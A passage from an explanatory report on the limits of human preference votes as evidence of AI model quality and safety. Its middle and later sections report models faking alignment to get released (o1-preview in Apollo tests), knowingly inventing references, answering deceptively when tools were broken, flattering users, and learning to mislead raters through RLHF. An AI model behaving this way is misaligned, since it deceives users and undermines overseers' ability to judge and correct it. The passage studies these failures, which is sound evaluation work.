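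However, GPT-4o was rated on cases with ECG images, and GPT-5 was not. All five models with ECG results failed on accuracy in at least 26% of ratings, while none of the other seven exceeded 18.4%, so the images probably explain much of the difference in accuracy. If the images also raised GPT-4o's rate of harmlessness failures, GPT-4o may have been the less harmful of the two on text alone. The researchers warn against using the table to compare models directly.

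A figure in the paper shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the twelve rows above give −0.06 when calculated from the strengths and +0.11 when calculated from the ranks, with 1 as the most preferred. The sign of the published correlation is also ambiguous. It would mean that preferred models failed more often if it was calculated from ranks, but less often if it was calculated from strengths, which would undercut the paper's title. The text mentions 13 models and the table lists 12, but the missing model could explain the discrepancy in the correlations only if it were an extreme outlier.

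The paper also gives conflicting rates of harmlessness failure. It reports 22% on short prompts and 37% on long ones, but no model in the table fails more than 18% of the time. The researchers may have counted failures differently in the two places.

The correlation of −0.06 doesn't prove that preference and safety are unrelated. With only twelve models, it is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to +0.5, and the differences in cases could hide a relation in either direction.

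Despite these problems, the results still show that models with similar preference scores can have very different failure rates. The strengths of gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash predict that gpt-oss-120b would get 52% of votes in a match between them, but it had two and a half times as many harmlessness failures. Neither model has ECG results in the table, but the two may still have received different text prompts, so the ratio is uncertain. The recommendation to publish failure rates next to preference scores doesn't depend on the disputed correlation.

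The researchers also suggest reversing every vote that contradicts the clinician's own rating of accuracy or harmlessness. This would change at most about 6% of the votes in the 5,168 comparisons. They report that reversing them changes the ranking materially, probably because some models are so close. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma, for example, are 0.01 apart.

GPT-4o's last place also depends on the test. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians who asked their own questions. GPT-4o ranked among the top three of twelve models, ahead of the reasoning model o1. Clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 votes. About a third of those reasons cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. But adjusting for length, formatting and citations barely changed the ratings (the adjusted and original ratings had a correlation of 0.96), so appearance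 alone does not explain the ranking.

### Agreement that feels like support

In emotional support, people may like the part of an answer that does harm. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the writer's view of what happened or who was to blame).

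The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default. The friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. Endorsement can be right when someone has been treated badly, but it can also reinforce a mistaken grievance. Endorsement is closely related to sycophancy, the excessive agreement that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

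Chi and colleagues then showed 90 of the replies to 94 American adults. They rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend version and 2.78 for the therapist version. The raters also marked which behaviours they saw. Two annotators from a university counselling programme had separately coded 60 of the replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of those 30 (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%).

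This blind spot may extend beyond endorsement, since the lay raters also missed a third of the reframing. The trained annotators are an uncertain standard because their agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The similar helpfulness ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the friend and therapist versions differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, a small difference for raters to notice. Comparing ratings of strongly endorsing replies with those of replies that endorsed nothing would be more informative. The raters were judging replies to other people's troubles, and nobody measured whether endorsement left anyone worse off. Still, a test that measured only helpfulness would have missed the difference between the two versions.

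### Behaviour that the answers do not reveal

A model can also write an acceptable answer for reasons that would worry its developer. The o1 system card describes tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo gave o1-preview a goal and strongly urged the model to pursue it. The model then found a file showing that its developers had a different goal. In one version of the test, it also found evidence that it would be released only if it followed the developers' goal. In the other version, it had already been released and had little oversight.

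o1-preview sometimes chose the developers' option during testing and wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so in order to be released and pursue its original goal later. A rater who saw only that choice would have had no reason to object. Putting the choices from both versions side by side could reveal the change, but only because the tester had built both situations. Apollo's strong instructions also mean that the test shows what the model can do, not how often it would do it in ordinary use.

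Some deception occurs in more ordinary conversations. OpenAI used an automatic monitor to check o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts. The monitor flagged 0.79% of the responses as deceptive. About half of these, 0.38% of the total, contained information that the model appeared to know was false. In one case, a user asked for more references about brownies. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not retrieve real web addresses, but it gave the user invented ones. A rater who clicked the links could have found that they were fake, but not that the model had knowingly made them up.

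Testers can design tasks to check for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tasks in which the company deliberately broke a model's web-browsing tools. o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so 11% of the time. A rater comparing the answers would not know that the tools had failed unless the tester said so, and might prefer a confident made-up answer to an admission of failure.

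### Asking experts which answer is safer

Preference data can provide direct evidence about safety if the tester chooses the prompts, raters and question for that purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. They tried to get help planning violent attacks. Each message went to both GPT-5's reasoning version and o3, with the models' names hidden, and the experts rated which response was safer. GPT-5 won 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%.

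About 4,450 independent votes would give an interval that narrow. But if the 25 people cast 178 votes each, with a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person, those votes would carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. The interval would then run from 59% to 71%, which would still give GPT-5 a clear lead. OpenAI adjusted the ratings for differences between users and conversations, which may partly account for this correlation.

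OpenAI attributes the result partly to the level of detail in the responses, presumably because a vaguer answer is less useful to an attacker. In most preference tests, raters favor more detailed responses. If OpenAI had asked the same experts which response was more helpful, they might well have chosen o3's.

Experts voting this way can catch dangers that an automatic grader's policy does not cover, and they can change tactics as a conversation develops. Ordinary votes are also useful. Clinicians usually voted for the answer they had rated safer, and one MedArena user rejected an answer because it cited a nonexistent reference. A model that suddenly loses votes among specialists deserves a closer look, even if its benchmark scores have not changed.

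But the 65.1% does not show how often GPT-5 gave an attacker something useful. Even if both responses were workable attack plans, the experts would have favoured the less complete one. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it produces a workable plan.

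## What happens when models are tuned to win votes

Besides comparing finished models, developers use votes to train new models and to choose which version to release. Both of these uses make later votes a poorer measure of quality.

### The feedback loop

A developer can use votes to train a reward model, then use the reward model to train a language model. The language model learns to produce the length, tone and layout that voters like, as well as the accuracy they like. Voters with similar tastes then favour the new version partly for its style, and their votes become training data for the next version.

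Changing a model's style can be a much easier way to win votes than improving its accuracy. Suppose two versions each answer 60% of questions correctly, independently of each other, and raters notice half the cases where only one is correct. If the new version wins 65% of the remaining votes on style, it wins 61% of all votes under the one-vote model used earlier for o1-preview, with no gain in accuracy. If the styles were equally popular, raising the new version's accuracy from 60% to 100% would win it only 60% of all votes.

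Votes can also shape a model without being used to train it. A developer who makes twenty versions and releases the voters' favourite ends up with a model that suits those voters. A developer can also enter a specially tuned version in a public ranking and release a different one, so the score is for a model customers can't use.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, to train small models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests,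 34 on average.

For the reading task, one reward model was trained on Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which answers came from the trained model.

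| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the second, raters did worse than chance. After training, the models' made-up evidence was more convincing and their answers contained fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

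Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage. The model could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so sounding plausible was almost the only way to score well.

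Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-vote setting with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the test with human raters.

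Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies cut long texts in training, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But a person with three minutes can still check some of the passage, which this reward model never saw. The experiment is good evidence that models learn to persuade when the reward cannot track the truth, but poor evidence of how often commercial training works that way.

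*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading use of true statements also became more common.

### A few hundred biased votes

A reward model can learn to favour formatted answers from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 pairs of answers, filtered to exclude the formatting under study. They then added pairs that differed only in formatting and always labelled the formatted answer as better. They tested the resulting reward models on other pairs of this kind, where an unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

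| Biased pairs added | Chose the answer with a list | Chose the answer with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Ordinary votes probably pose less danger than these numbers suggest. The added pairs all favored the same style, and the filtering had removed examples that might have contradicted them. Real voters prefer bold text only somewhat more often than not, so a large set of votes includes many in which the plainer answer won.

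But later training can enlarge even a small bias. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train a language model, that model produced more lists and bold text than before, even with the reward model trained without the added pairs. A language model can add bold text to almost any answer, which is easier than making the answer more accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had begun withdrawing it by the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released the update despite having several layers of testing.

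Users' approval influenced the update at two stages. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, it ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of users who were given the update with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

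Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval, so testing whether users approved of it was a weak check.

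Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told the Times of a stronger warning. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, its other evaluations looked good, and it put the users' reactions ahead of the testers' doubts.

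The complaints that began within days came from OpenAI's most vocal users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Neither account reports what share of all users disliked HH, and most may have still preferred its answers when judging them one at a time. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up that day, before they spend their savings on the plan and regret it.

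OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These measures help because they let someone overrule the votes.

The withdrawal did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, as too sycophantic. The late-March version is almost certainly the one that Willison (2025) recorded in second place on Arena, with the best score of the GPT-4o versions compared earlier. It had also improved in mathematics, science and coding, so flattery need not explain its rank.

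### The protest over GPT-5

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users called it colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

The protest is good evidence that GPT-4o gave these people something that GPT-5 did not. For someone who wants company or a partner in writing fiction, warmth is part of what makes a model good. But people also become attached to a model for reasons that don't make it better for a new user. The protesters had spent months learning which prompts worked with GPT-4o and only days with GPT-5. Some may also have missed GPT-4o's tendency to agree with them, which OpenAI was trying to reduce.

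Users' attachment to a model is even weaker evidence of its accuracy or safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A user could therefore reasonably miss the old model and still get safer advice from the new one. In the blind short-story test, the readers, who had no history with either model, leaned towards GPT-5.

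OpenAI could have tested how much of the protest was about the answers themselves by inviting the people who complained to have new conversations with both models, unnamed, over several weeks. If they had kept choosing GPT-4o, that would have shown that its manner mattered to them. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they were probably missing a familiar name or resenting a change made without their consent.

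Commercial pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November with a more casual tone, which a reviewer for VICE (2025) initially found friendly but not sycophantic. A developer who selects models by daily use can create the same loop as one who selects them by votes.

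### Meta's special version of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download but advertised an Arena score from a different version. That version ranked second on Arena, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later.

Meta had labelled the Arena entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But the label did not show that the score belonged to a model the public could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to change its rules. The Decoder's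 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the special version by only three places. The released version ranked 30 places below the special one, so the adjustment evidently did not remove most of the special version's advantage. Some of the remaining advantage came from tone and emojis, since the special version fell further once Arena adjusted for them, and some may have come from better answers.

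### Private testing on Arena

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with those companies on Arena. The team identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A company could test many versions privately, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished.

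The highest of several scores is usually partly luck. To demonstrate this, Cohere submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap slightly too large for chance to be the likely explanation.

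Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but they reported about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another, which is inconsistent. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' scores varied. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that new votes would eventually erase that gain.

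The two sides measured different things. Arena's simulation in *Feedback on Figure 7* used identical submissions, so any gain came from luck. With 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points. The best of 50 such scores should be above the average by about 2.25 times that, which gives Arena's 11 points. But real candidates differ, and if their true scores typically vary by 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average and will keep its lead when new votes are collected.

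Arena considers that kind of gain legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is right if the winner gives better answers, but Arena's votes can't establish that when the candidates differ mainly in charm. Willison objected that Arena's first reply did not address the selection of winners. Publishing only the released model's score does not solve this problem if the developer chose that model for its score.

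Large companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. This data helps companies prepare models for Arena because prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. To estimate the data's value, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and also tested the copies on the MMLU exam.

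| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that an LLM judge, not people, decided the ArenaHard contests. MMLU's multiple-choice questions also would not detect better explanations or advice. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts without improving exam scores, but not whether the answers were more useful to people.

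Arena denied giving large companies special treatment, but it did change some rules. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if the site had capacity. In its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that May, Arena promised to publish a list of retired models and release all votes behind the ranking. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also marked the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. In September it extended the provisional label to any model it had first tested anonymously.

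Under rules that Arena (2026) published in April, a developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. This addresses what Meta did with Llama 4. But developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of private versions, such as to three at a time, and to publish every score.

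### Answers that a program can check

Developers can reduce the incentive to please raters by training models on problems with checkable answers, as they do with reasoning models. In mathematics, a program can reward only correct final answers, so a persuasive explanation gets no reward if the answer is wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness in a side experiment, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

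The check has to be thorough, however. Their main programming experiment also used an automatic reward, but it consisted of only two simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests, including new ones that the students wrote. A developer who wants working software has to test unusual inputs too, and large programs have too many of these to list.

For open-ended requests such as a personal letter, developers still have to rely on people's votes, a reward model trained on votes, or a rubric that reflects someone's idea of a good letter. A reasoning model also needs this kind of training to be pleasant to use. OpenAI says it considers correctness and whether users like the answers, among other things, when choosing rewards for ChatGPT. Even in mathematics, developers can check the final answer and still tune the explanation around it for votes.

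This difference may help explain why raters preferred o1-preview in mathematics and coding but not in some writing tasks, though OpenAI has not published enough about either model's training to confirm this.
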